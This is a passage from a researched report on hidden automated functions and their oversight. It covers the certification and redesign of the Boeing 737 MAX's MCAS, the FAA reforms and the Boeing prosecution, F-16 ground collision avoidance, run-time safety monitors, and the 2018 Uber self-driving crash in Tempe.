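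The FAA initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for itself and delegated the other 35. It later delegated more, including safety documents related to MCAS that it had first kept. The Special Committee presents this late delegation as a sign of care, since it came after several years of design review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had not been involved enough to judge Boeing's work on MCAS independently, and believed that greater involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The Joint Review's position is more convincing, because years of review would not have helped when the documents did not describe the version that Boeing was going to build.

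According to the Special Committee, information that Boeing supplied early in the project also determined which parts the FAA would oversee directly. If a function looks routine in those early papers, the FAA gives it little scrutiny and is unlikely to discover that it is not routine. Other authorities have published criteria for what a manufacturer must bring to them, such as how critical or novel an item is. The technical review could not tell how Boeing and the FAA had decided what the FAA would oversee.

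Boeing's unit for delegated certification work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Those 24 covered five families of airliner, made the findings that the FAA had not delegated, and audited Boeing's work. The Special Committee counted 1,004 engineering members in Boeing's unit, or about 42 for every FAA engineer. This ratio leaves the FAA engineers little time to look for something the documents omit, though it is not alarming in itself, because delegation is meant to let a small staff oversee a large one.

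Boeing's staff could have told the FAA themselves, but company procedures discouraged it. A unit member with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. Boeing allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical questions about an FAA method of showing compliance, and the employee then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The technical review also found signs of undue pressure on unit members. The FAA office had also interviewed them, made a formal finding of undue pressure and required corrective action.

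The technical review concluded that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the authority stays adequately engaged. The Special Committee called the delegation system "appropriate and effective", although it wanted the FAA and industry to address undue pressure and clarify when unit members may speak directly to FAA specialists. The House committee's staff described "grossly insufficient oversight" resulting from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

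The technical review's findings support the charge of insufficient oversight. Regulatory capture is harder to establish, because a small staff with late and incomplete documents could have missed MCAS without any wish to favour Boeing. Congress had also encouraged delegation for years. In October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, it passed a law telling the FAA to move towards using delegation fully.

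### Certification engineers and training evaluators

One branch of the FAA certifies aircraft, and another, the Flight Standards Service, oversees how airlines operate them. Flight Standards pilots form the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which advises on operations during certification, and the Flight Standardization Board, which sets the minimum training. The Special Committee noted that the two branches have separate policies, leadership and cultures, and that design and operational requirements could become disconnected.

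The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification side had not explained MCAS well enough for the evaluation pilots to understand what it would mean in airline service. The board also had no way of knowing how much it had missed, because it could ask only about differences that Boeing had listed, and nobody had mentioned that MCAS had been extended.

The FAA raised a concern with Boeing that the changes from the 737 NG might together require more training than Level B, even if no single change did. Boeing replied that there was no precedent in its earlier projects for assessing the changes together, and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

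The evaluation flights were also unlikely to expose the problem. An experienced airline captain flew in the left seat with a test pilot in the right, and the flights did not evaluate how the two worked as a crew. The panel did not consider Boeing's test pilots or the FAA's evaluation pilots representative of the people who would fly the MAX. It wanted the FAA to use airline captains and first officers with a range of experience.

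The Special Committee likewise wanted the evaluation pilots involved earlier and told of design changes made after the first certification plan. But it did not fault the original training decision, reporting that the FAA had seen no need for extra training given the information it had at the time. That defence is fair to the evaluators, but whether Boeing had withheld information became a criminal matter.

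### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling on the case by the Fifth Circuit appeals court, the department alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged. In return, the department agreed to defer the prosecution and drop it after three years if Boeing kept to the terms, which included paying about $2.5 billion.

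Prosecutors separately charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, with defrauding Boeing's airline customers by deceiving the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the extension of MCAS. A jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal does not contradict Boeing's admission, because Forkner and Boeing faced different charges and a company's admission does not bind a former employee at trial. The defence was also consistent with the technical review's account of poor communication about MCAS within Boeing.

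The agreement with Boeing was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX on an Alaska Airlines flight, according to an article by a lawyer for the victims' families (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

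The Department of Justice then signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025 and asked the court to dismiss the charge, according to its case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

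Some of the families appealed, and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that the department had not violated their right to confer with prosecutors, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

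Boeing has admitted to misleading the FAA, but no jury has tried the charge against the company. The rulings also do not settle what caused the accidents. The Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That explanation leaves out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the maintenance errors, all of which the accident investigators described.

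### The 2020 reform act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes a provision specifically on background functions. If a system on an airliner operates something needed to control the aircraft, or changes the aircraft's flight path or speed, without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must tell the FAA how the system is designed, what it is for and how it can fail. The manufacturer must also disclose any handling problem that it has corrected with software, and report later changes that would materially alter what it has submitted. The FAA must make sure that the manuals describe such a system and tell crews what to do if it fails.

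MCAS would have met the description in several ways. It moved the stabilizer without a command, it used software to correct the aircraft's handling, and its authority grew after Boeing had submitted its first documents. The duty also applies regardless of the hazard grade the manufacturer gives the function, so the manufacturer cannot avoid it by making an optimistic assumption about pilots.

The word "materially" leaves more room for error. Boeing had seen no need to revise its safety assessment for the low-speed version, and a company that made the same judgement today might not report the change. The act partly guards against this by requiring the FAA to set milestones during certification for considering whether a system has changed enough to count as novel or unusual.

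The act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on a design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, or the review of its safety assessment, until the FAA has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. Routine tasks are exempt. Whether the limit applies depends on the severity grade, which may itself depend on the assumptions the FAA is supposed to check. Boeing graded unwanted MCAS activation as hazardous in the wider flight envelope, so the limit would probably have covered MCAS. But it might not cover a function whose failure the manufacturer grades as major throughout the envelope because it expects pilots to intervene.

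The act also covers company staff who work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA must approve new unit members, and the act protects their contact with FAA staff and penalises managers who interfere with their work. These measures address the barriers that the technical review found, although employees can only report dangers they have recognised.

The technical review had found very few human factors specialists in the FAA's certification offices. Congress ordered a human factors education programme for FAA staff and a research centre on automation and human factors. It also required manufacturers' operational evaluations to include airline pilots, which should give a better idea of how ordinary crews respond than flights by test pilots alone. It told the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates with foreign authorities, but did not abolish such certificates.

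### Progress since the act

The FAA has carried out some of the reforms through new rules. In 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to have a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company, as the act directed and the Special Committee had recommended. It also revised section 25.1309 that year. An industry working group had recommended that revision in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed it up, complaining that the delay let applicants use "geriatric guidance".

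The FAA testified to Congress that it continually examined its oversight as it carried out its legal duties, and that it maintained rigorous oversight of Boeing's manufacturing. It also said that Congress had since extended several provisions of the 2020 act and added annual training for members of delegated units.

FLYING's *DOT Audit* describes a 2024 report in which the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories and had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked. The FAA agreed with all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations. The audit concerned production rather than design approval, but it shows that requiring a safety process is easier than finding out whether it makes a difference.

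An audit published on 21 April 2026 is more relevant to hidden functions. It examined how the FAA had handled the MAX engines' load reduction device, which can send oil into the air supply after a bird strike. According to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026), the inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA assessed and handled the danger, even though the agency had mostly followed its procedures. The FAA board responsible for corrective action had not fully resolved several concerns that accident investigators had raised.

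That audit did not measure the FAA's progress against the 2020 act, and the act's disclosure duty might not have led a manufacturer to disclose the device. The device does not operate the flight controls, and it acts only after the engine is badly damaged. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that it falls outside a provision written with MCAS in mind, even though pilots need to know about the smoke.

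## Designs that stay safe without the pilot's help

Besides telling pilots and the authority about a function so that they have a chance to catch its failures, a designer can make the failures harmless, so that nobody has to catch them in time. The FAA required this only after the Ethiopian accident. In November 2018, it studied the Lion Air flight that had landed safely in Jakarta and concluded that an average crew with no prior awareness could work out the failure and handle it with existing procedures. Two years later, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

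### Ways to make a failure harmless

The simplest protection is to limit the function's authority. A yaw damper that can move the rudder only a few degrees cannot do much damage, whatever goes wrong inside it. But a function needs enough authority to do its job, which is why Boeing increased MCAS's authority at low speeds. The limit also has to cover the combined effect of all the function's commands, whereas the original MCAS limited only each individual command.

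A function can also compare independent sensors and switch itself off when they disagree. This suits functions that the aircraft can do without, such as MCAS. But if pilots cannot fly an aircraft without its main computers, those computers have to be *fail-operational*, meaning that a backup keeps working after the first failure. This requires more sensors and computers.

Designers can also limit repetition by allowing a function to act only once for each event that calls for it, and they can let the pilot's command override the function. The original MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches but then resumed. An override of that kind protects only a pilot who keeps using it.

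### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing used all of these protections when it rewrote the MCAS software, and the FAA published most of the limits.

| Hazard in the original design | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could set off MCAS | The computer compares both angle-of-attack sensors | A difference above 5.5 degrees for a set time switches off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight |
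| MCAS repeated its command after each pilot correction | One activation for each period at a high angle of attack | 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement in total, less at higher speed |
| Repeated commands could exceed what the elevator could counter | A cap on movement away from the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acted | Set so that the pilot can hold level flight with the column alone |
| A computer fault could run the stabilizer | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands | One second of accumulated disagreement |

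Boeing chose a 5.5-degree threshold to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. A smaller threshold would switch MCAS off when nothing was wrong, and a larger one would let more false data through. The Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high and the two Ethiopian sensors differed by about 60, so either fault would have disabled MCAS once the flaps were up. The crew would have seen a caution and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light, which require no action.

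The new activation rule would probably have kept MCAS from activating on those flights even without the comparison. The measured angle of attack must now go from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. A sensor stuck on a high reading since takeoff never shows that change.

When the two readings are close enough to pass the comparison, the computer takes the median of the two readings and its previous result. If the previous result was 5 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 9, the computer keeps 5, so a reading that swings rapidly up and down has little effect.

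The pilot's trim switches still interrupt MCAS, but releasing them no longer resets how far MCAS can move the stabilizer. If MCAS has moved it 1 degree out of a permitted 2.5 when the pilot trims, MCAS can add at most 1.5 degrees afterwards, and only if the angle of attack is still high and rising. When the angle falls again, MCAS removes the nose-down trim it has added since the pilot's last input, leaving the pilot's setting in place.

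Pulling back on the column still does not stop MCAS, but Boeing made sure that pilots can always use the column to counteract it. If the stabilizer reaches the cap, MCAS and speed trim shut down for the rest of the flight. The FAA does not expect this to happen, given the other changes, and describes the cap as an additional level of safety.

### A fault inside the computer

The last row of the table covers a danger that played no part in either accident. The FAA set up a Technical Advisory Board of experts who had not worked on the original certification. Its report, *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX Maneuvering* (2020), lists a possible failure of a flight control computer's processor or memory, found during certification tests in Boeing's engineering simulator. The failure could run the stabilizer, and the crew would have had to respond promptly. The FAA considered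 it extremely remote, but Boeing still had to remove the dependence on the pilot.

Its answer was the *cross-FCC trim monitor* (FCC stands for flight control computer). One computer commands the trim while the other stands by. The standby computer uses the same input data to work out what the trim command should be, and compares the result with the active computer's command. The active computer checks the standby in the same way. A counter increases while they disagree and decreases while they agree. When it reaches one second, the computer that found the fault takes over the trim and blocks the other's commands.

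At the MCAS rate, a runaway would move the stabilizer roughly 0.3 degrees before the monitor stopped it. That is about a quarter of the movement allowed under the old assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

This monitor cannot detect a bad sensor because both computers use the same input data. They would make the same wrong calculation and their results would match, much as the backup computer on Qantas 72 repeated the first one's mistake. Comparing the two sensors covers that fault, but it cannot replace the monitor.

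### What the redesign left open

The Technical Advisory Board found the new design compliant and safe, on the condition that 11 actions were completed. All 11 were complete when it reported in November 2020. The board also listed eight broader items to address later, four of which were still open. One of these was to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority so that pilots know what to deal with first.

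MCAS can still run on a single sensor. If an electrical fault makes one sensor's data detectably invalid, the computers ignore that sensor and use the other, which they can no longer check. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because even then MCAS could give only one command of up to 2.5 degrees. The second reason is stronger, since sensors often fail together from a shared cause such as ice. Switching MCAS off after the first failure would have been simpler, and Boeing classified the loss of MCAS as minor, which suggests that doing so would have had little effect on safety.

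The comparison also misses any error smaller than 5.5 degrees and any error that affects both sensors alike. Boeing included a small error of this kind among seven failures prepared for simulator tests with four airline crews. The others included a sensor reading 40 degrees wrong, a sensor torn off just after the aircraft began to lift its nose, and a computer sending false trim commands. Each crew faced at least four of the seven and had no instructions to take particular actions. These tests were fairer than those of 2012, which left out the effects of a false sensor reading. Four crews are far too few to show how often pilots would fail, but a design that does not rely on a quick response needs less evidence on that point.

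A larger objection is that the 2020 redesign protected only the stabilizer. A false angle-of-attack reading could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed and altitude readings on one side, and the crew would still have to work out which side was correct. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, and this is the main argument for a third source of data.

### The third source

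Congress took up the demand in 2022, as a condition of exempting the remaining MAX models from the rule on modern alerting systems. The law requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reported the condition more narrowly, as a third angle-of-attack sensor.

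Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each of the aircraft's two existing vanes (small pivoting fins that sense the airflow) behaves as a working vane would. Boeing added these monitors instead of a third vane. A working vane should swing briefly to a high value at liftoff and read near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that heats it. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and the side that has failed.

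The checks give a reason to distrust one vane in particular, which a comparison of two sensors cannot do. They also act before the false reading reaches the airspeed calculation and the stick shaker. They seem able to catch the faults in both accidents. The Lion Air vane would have read about 20 degrees when it should have been near zero, and on the Ethiopian flight the reading jumped to 74.5 degrees as a caution light for the sensor's heating came on.

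Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and the MAX for failures of these sensors and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence about faults that have already occurred, but it comes from the manufacturer and cannot cover a fault that nobody has seen. The three checks described above might not catch a vane that froze in cruise at a believable angle, as two did on the Lufthansa A321. Adding a third vane of the same type might not help, since it could freeze with the others.

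Pilots also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, which Canada's regulator had demanded as part of the MAX's return to service. With the switch, they don't have to reach awkwardly for a circuit breaker. Boeing describes it as a backup in case the monitors fail to detect a fault.

The FAA approved the MAX 10, the first airliner to carry the system, on 20 October 2026. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), the approval triggered two deadlines. Every newly certificated MAX must have the enhancements from October 2027, and airlines must have fitted them to the existing fleet by October 2029. Until that second deadline, nearly eleven years after the Lion Air 610 crash, a MAX without the enhancements can fly with only the 2020 protections.

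### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Many US Air Force F-16 fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has far more authority than MCAS ever had. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. It monitors in the background, but pilots know about it and can't miss it when it acts.

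The Air Force had tried warnings first. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had received six warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. A warning cannot help a pilot who has lost consciousness. The systems also tended to warn too early, which annoyed pilots so much that they ignored the warnings or switched the systems off.

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by the NASA manager of the test project, gives the three aims of the design in order of priority:

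1. Do no harm. The system should take control only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the last of Auto GCAS's priorities, which matters when its aims conflict. If the system cannot confirm that its data is reliable, it should not intervene, even though it may then fail to prevent a crash. Not intervening leaves the pilot no worse off than without Auto GCAS, whereas a false pull-up in formation or near the ground could kill someone who was in no danger.

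The system needs no sensors beyond those the aircraft already has. It works in a continuous cycle:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion and selects the area of a digital terrain map that the aircraft could reach.
2. It divides that area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. This turns the landscape into a simple profile that overstates the ground's height wherever it is wrong.
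3. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The calculation includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull of 5 g and a climb, and allows for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
4. It compares that path with the terrain profile, with a margin for errors in both.
5. While the path clears the ground, nothing happens. When the path is about to touch the profile, the system runs an integrity check and the autopilot flies the recovery. Control then returns to the pilot.

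### Why it waits

Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, but a pilot who has seen the ground will normally pull up before the last possible moment. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. By waiting until that moment to intervene, the system can distinguish these pilots from those who are simply flying low, even though it has no information about the pilot's condition.

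The test team measured the margin as *available reaction time*, the interval between the moment a recovery should begin and the moment it would be too late. Time works better than height because the height an aircraft loses in a given time depends on its dive angle. At 500 knots, an aircraft loses about 900 feet in 1.5 seconds in a 45-degree dive, but only about 110 feet in a 5-degree descent. A fixed margin of 900 feet would suit the steep dive, but in the shallow descent it would trigger the system some 12 seconds before the last moment to recover, when almost any pilot would still be in full control.

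Waiting leaves little room for error, so the tests reduced the available reaction time in stages. The team simulated every run beforehand and started with at least 4 seconds. For selected runs, they reduced this to 3, then 2, and finally 1.5 seconds. The crew could stop the sequence when they reached the limit of their comfort. The tests covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum and included vertical dives and inverted flight.

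### Test results and recorded saves

The research had begun in the 1980s on a modified F-16, which made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1998, according to *F-16 Reference*, a US and Swedish team flew 29 flights with more than 350 test manoeuvres, partly to look for situations where the system might get in a pilot's way. The tests that led to production took more than 141 flight hours and produced more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. On the last flight, the pilot flew low enough for an engineer on board to see dirt coming off the desert floor, and the system did not activate.

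The Air Force began fielding the F-16's collision-avoidance system in autumn 2014, according to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014). The system went into the F-35 in 2019. By 2020, more than 600 F-16s had the system, which pilots can override, according to Defence Blog. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one of these cases, in which an allied pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

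AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98 per cent is the developer's estimate. The saves are stronger evidence, because a diving aircraft whose pilot is unconscious would almost certainly crash without the system. But AFRL gives no count of unwanted activations in service, so the evidence that the system prevents collisions is stronger than the evidence that it meets the two higher-ranked aims.

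Airliners could not use Auto GCAS unchanged, because their passengers are not trained or equipped for a 5 g pull, and a gentler recovery has to begin earlier, when a competent crew may still be about to act. The system's ranking of aims, which includes "do no harm", carries over more easily. The original MCAS had no equivalent of that aim, since it never checked whether the reading from its one sensor was plausible.

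### Run-time monitors

Auto GCAS, the two MAX computers and Boeing's vane checks share a structure in which a simpler, trusted component, called a *run-time monitor*, watches a more complex one and takes over or limits it when a safety boundary is near. In Auto GCAS, the complex component is the pilot. This structure is attractive for software that engineers cannot fully analyse or test, because they can focus their proof on the monitor.

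The standards body ASTM International describes the general form in its standard F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and ASTM extended the standard to aircraft systems in general in 2021. The standard divides the system into a complex function, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch that determines which function controls the aircraft. Another component checks the input data before the monitor uses it. The switch normally passes on the complex function's commands, but when the monitor finds that the aircraft is about to cross a set boundary, the switch selects a recovery function instead.

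The boundary has to be set short of the true limit of safety, because detecting the problem, switching and recovering all take time. Designers also have to decide when, if ever, the complex function gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is climbing away. The revised MAX software keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight after a sensor disagreement, which gives up the function but avoids readmission, the step that went wrong on Qantas 72.

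### What has to be proved about the monitor

An applicant who relies on a monitor must show that it detects every dangerous approach to the boundary in time, and that the recovery works from any state where the switch might trigger it. No single fault may disable both the complex function and its monitor. A false activation must also be safe, which is easy to overlook. The table uses invented figures for a function that gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours and a monitor that trips falsely once in 1,000 hours.

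| Route to a catastrophe | Calculation | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a dangerous command, one time in a million | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The monitor trips but the recovery fails, one time in a million | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A false trip causes a catastrophe, one time in ten million | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The total of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is within the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a single catastrophic condition. But if one false trip in 100,000 ended in catastrophe, false trips alone would contribute 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit, even if the monitor never missed anything.

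The monitor's miss rate must be measured in the situations where the complex function goes wrong. If both use the same faulty sensor, the monitor may miss nearly every dangerous command that results, even if it performs well in other tests.

A monitor can also have a latent failure. Suppose it breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the fault it guards against occurs at 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a test finds the breakage every 1,000 hours, the monitor is broken for an average of 0.5 per cent of the time, and the fault occurs while the monitor is broken at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. With a test every two hours, that rate falls to about 10⁻¹¹. For this reason, the MAX computers test parts of the trim monitor, including the switches that block the other computer's commands, at power-up and after every landing.

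Applicants can give a monitor too much credit, just as they can a pilot. Boeing's fault tree for a stabilizer runaway at low altitude contained an error about an automatic trim monitor, and the Technical Advisory Board had Boeing trace the error's root cause.

### Nuisance trips

During Boeing's development flights, early versions of the MAX's trim monitoring falsely triggered a "STAB OUT OF TRIM" light because the two computers were working from slightly different input data. To bring their calculations closer together, Boeing had the standby computer use the active one's elevator commands directly. This made the computers less independent. A corrupted elevator command could now cause errors in both, so Boeing added another monitor to check the command. Each step was reasonable, but together they made the protection against a rare computer fault much more complicated than having one computer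 check another.

False alarms also affect how people use a system. The F-16's early warnings were of little use once pilots had switched them off, and an airline may come to treat a caution light as routine if it repeatedly comes on without cause. Loosening the threshold reduces nuisance trips but lets a real fault go further before the monitor acts.

### Late handovers

A monitor that waits until the last moment to act is dangerous if a person must then fly the recovery. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) point out in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that present autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which may bring the pilot back in at the worst possible time. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because an autopilot flies the recovery and needs no time to understand the situation.

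The MAX update includes such a handover. In several modes, the older autopilot kept following its path after the stick shaker started, even if that meant raising the nose further. The new one disconnects after one second. This is safer than continuing towards a stall, but it leaves the pilot with a slow aircraft and a shaking column. With the flaps down, the new autopilot also stops trimming nose-up shortly before the handover, so that the pilot does not have to take over an aircraft trimmed for a steeper climb. A low-airspeed alert comes even earlier.

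Eraslan and colleagues propose showing pilots how much control movement the autopilot has left. They call this reserve *capacity for manoeuvre*, and it shrinks as the autopilot works harder to compensate for a fault. A pilot who sees it shrinking can take over, or help the autopilot by entering information about the fault, before the reserve is gone. In simulator trials, both arrangements kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left more reserve. The participants were one airline pilot and several university students, all trained for the task, so the trials are weak evidence of how a surprised crew would perform. Displaying the reserve does address Bainbridge's point that automation can hide a growing fault.

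### Monitors as background functions

A monitor acts without a command and often without the operator noticing, so it can itself meet the definition of a background function. When the MAX's trim monitor trips in manual flight, one computer takes trim control away from the other. The crew may first learn of this from the "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light during a routine check before descent. If the faulty computer cannot report its own failure, a different light signals the fault after landing, once the aircraft has slowed below 30 knots. The delay is defensible because the crew has no action to take in flight and the checklist prohibits another takeoff with that light on.

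It would be harder to defend for a monitor that changes what the pilots see or what the aircraft will do next. On the Lufthansa A321, the computers' own check rejected the one accurate sensor, and the crew then spent time on the wrong unit. Boeing's new vane monitors can similarly withhold a sensor's data or replace it with a default value. If they reject a healthy vane, the "AOA FAIL" message will point the crew to the wrong side.

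## Silent interventions in automated road vehicles

Carmakers also rely on drivers to catch the automation's errors, but drivers rarely have any training on the vehicle and may have only a second or two to act. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but, as designed, suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator in the driving seat.

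### The Tempe crash

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
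|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
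| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The system used an object's class and past positions to predict its path. Whenever the system changed the class, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. Its designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian.

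The one-second delay, which Uber called *action suppression*, began when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber added it because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car then braked if it could avoid the crash within both limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

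A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that Uber's braking limits mattered at least as much as the delay. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had braked at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it might still have hit her, but much more slowly. The earlier failure was more serious, because the system had tracked her for 4.4 seconds before predicting a collision.

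### What the operator was told

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency.

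The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included closed-course exercises with dummies as jaywalkers. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor, though its description of the training does not list action suppression among the topics.

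The car gave the operator no indication when suppression began. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, and the first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an operator watching the pedestrian could not have told whether the car was about to brake or was no longer trying to avoid the collision. At that speed, the car travelled about 20 metres for every second an operator waited to find out.

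Tempe is a less clear case of hidden automation than the MAX accidents, because the operator knew that her job was to catch the system's mistakes and could have seen the danger through the windscreen. But Uber had evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the cameras that filmed them. In autumn 2017 it also cut the crew from two people to one, after a simpler tablet made it easier to log events. The second person's main task had been logging, but the NTSB regarded that person as a further safeguard.

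### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

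Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and angle. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

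After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems, so that the factory system could stay on. It also removed action suppression and made its software keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

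Arizona's rules also relied on the operator. An order issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty vehicles to state that the vehicles could reach a safe condition, such as a stop, if the system failed. Companies that tested with a person on board did not have to submit a statement.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, formally accounts for the driver's response. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S), exposure (E) and *controllability* (C). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm. Those people are usually drivers, but the consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps clear. The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs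 from A to D, with D the most demanding.

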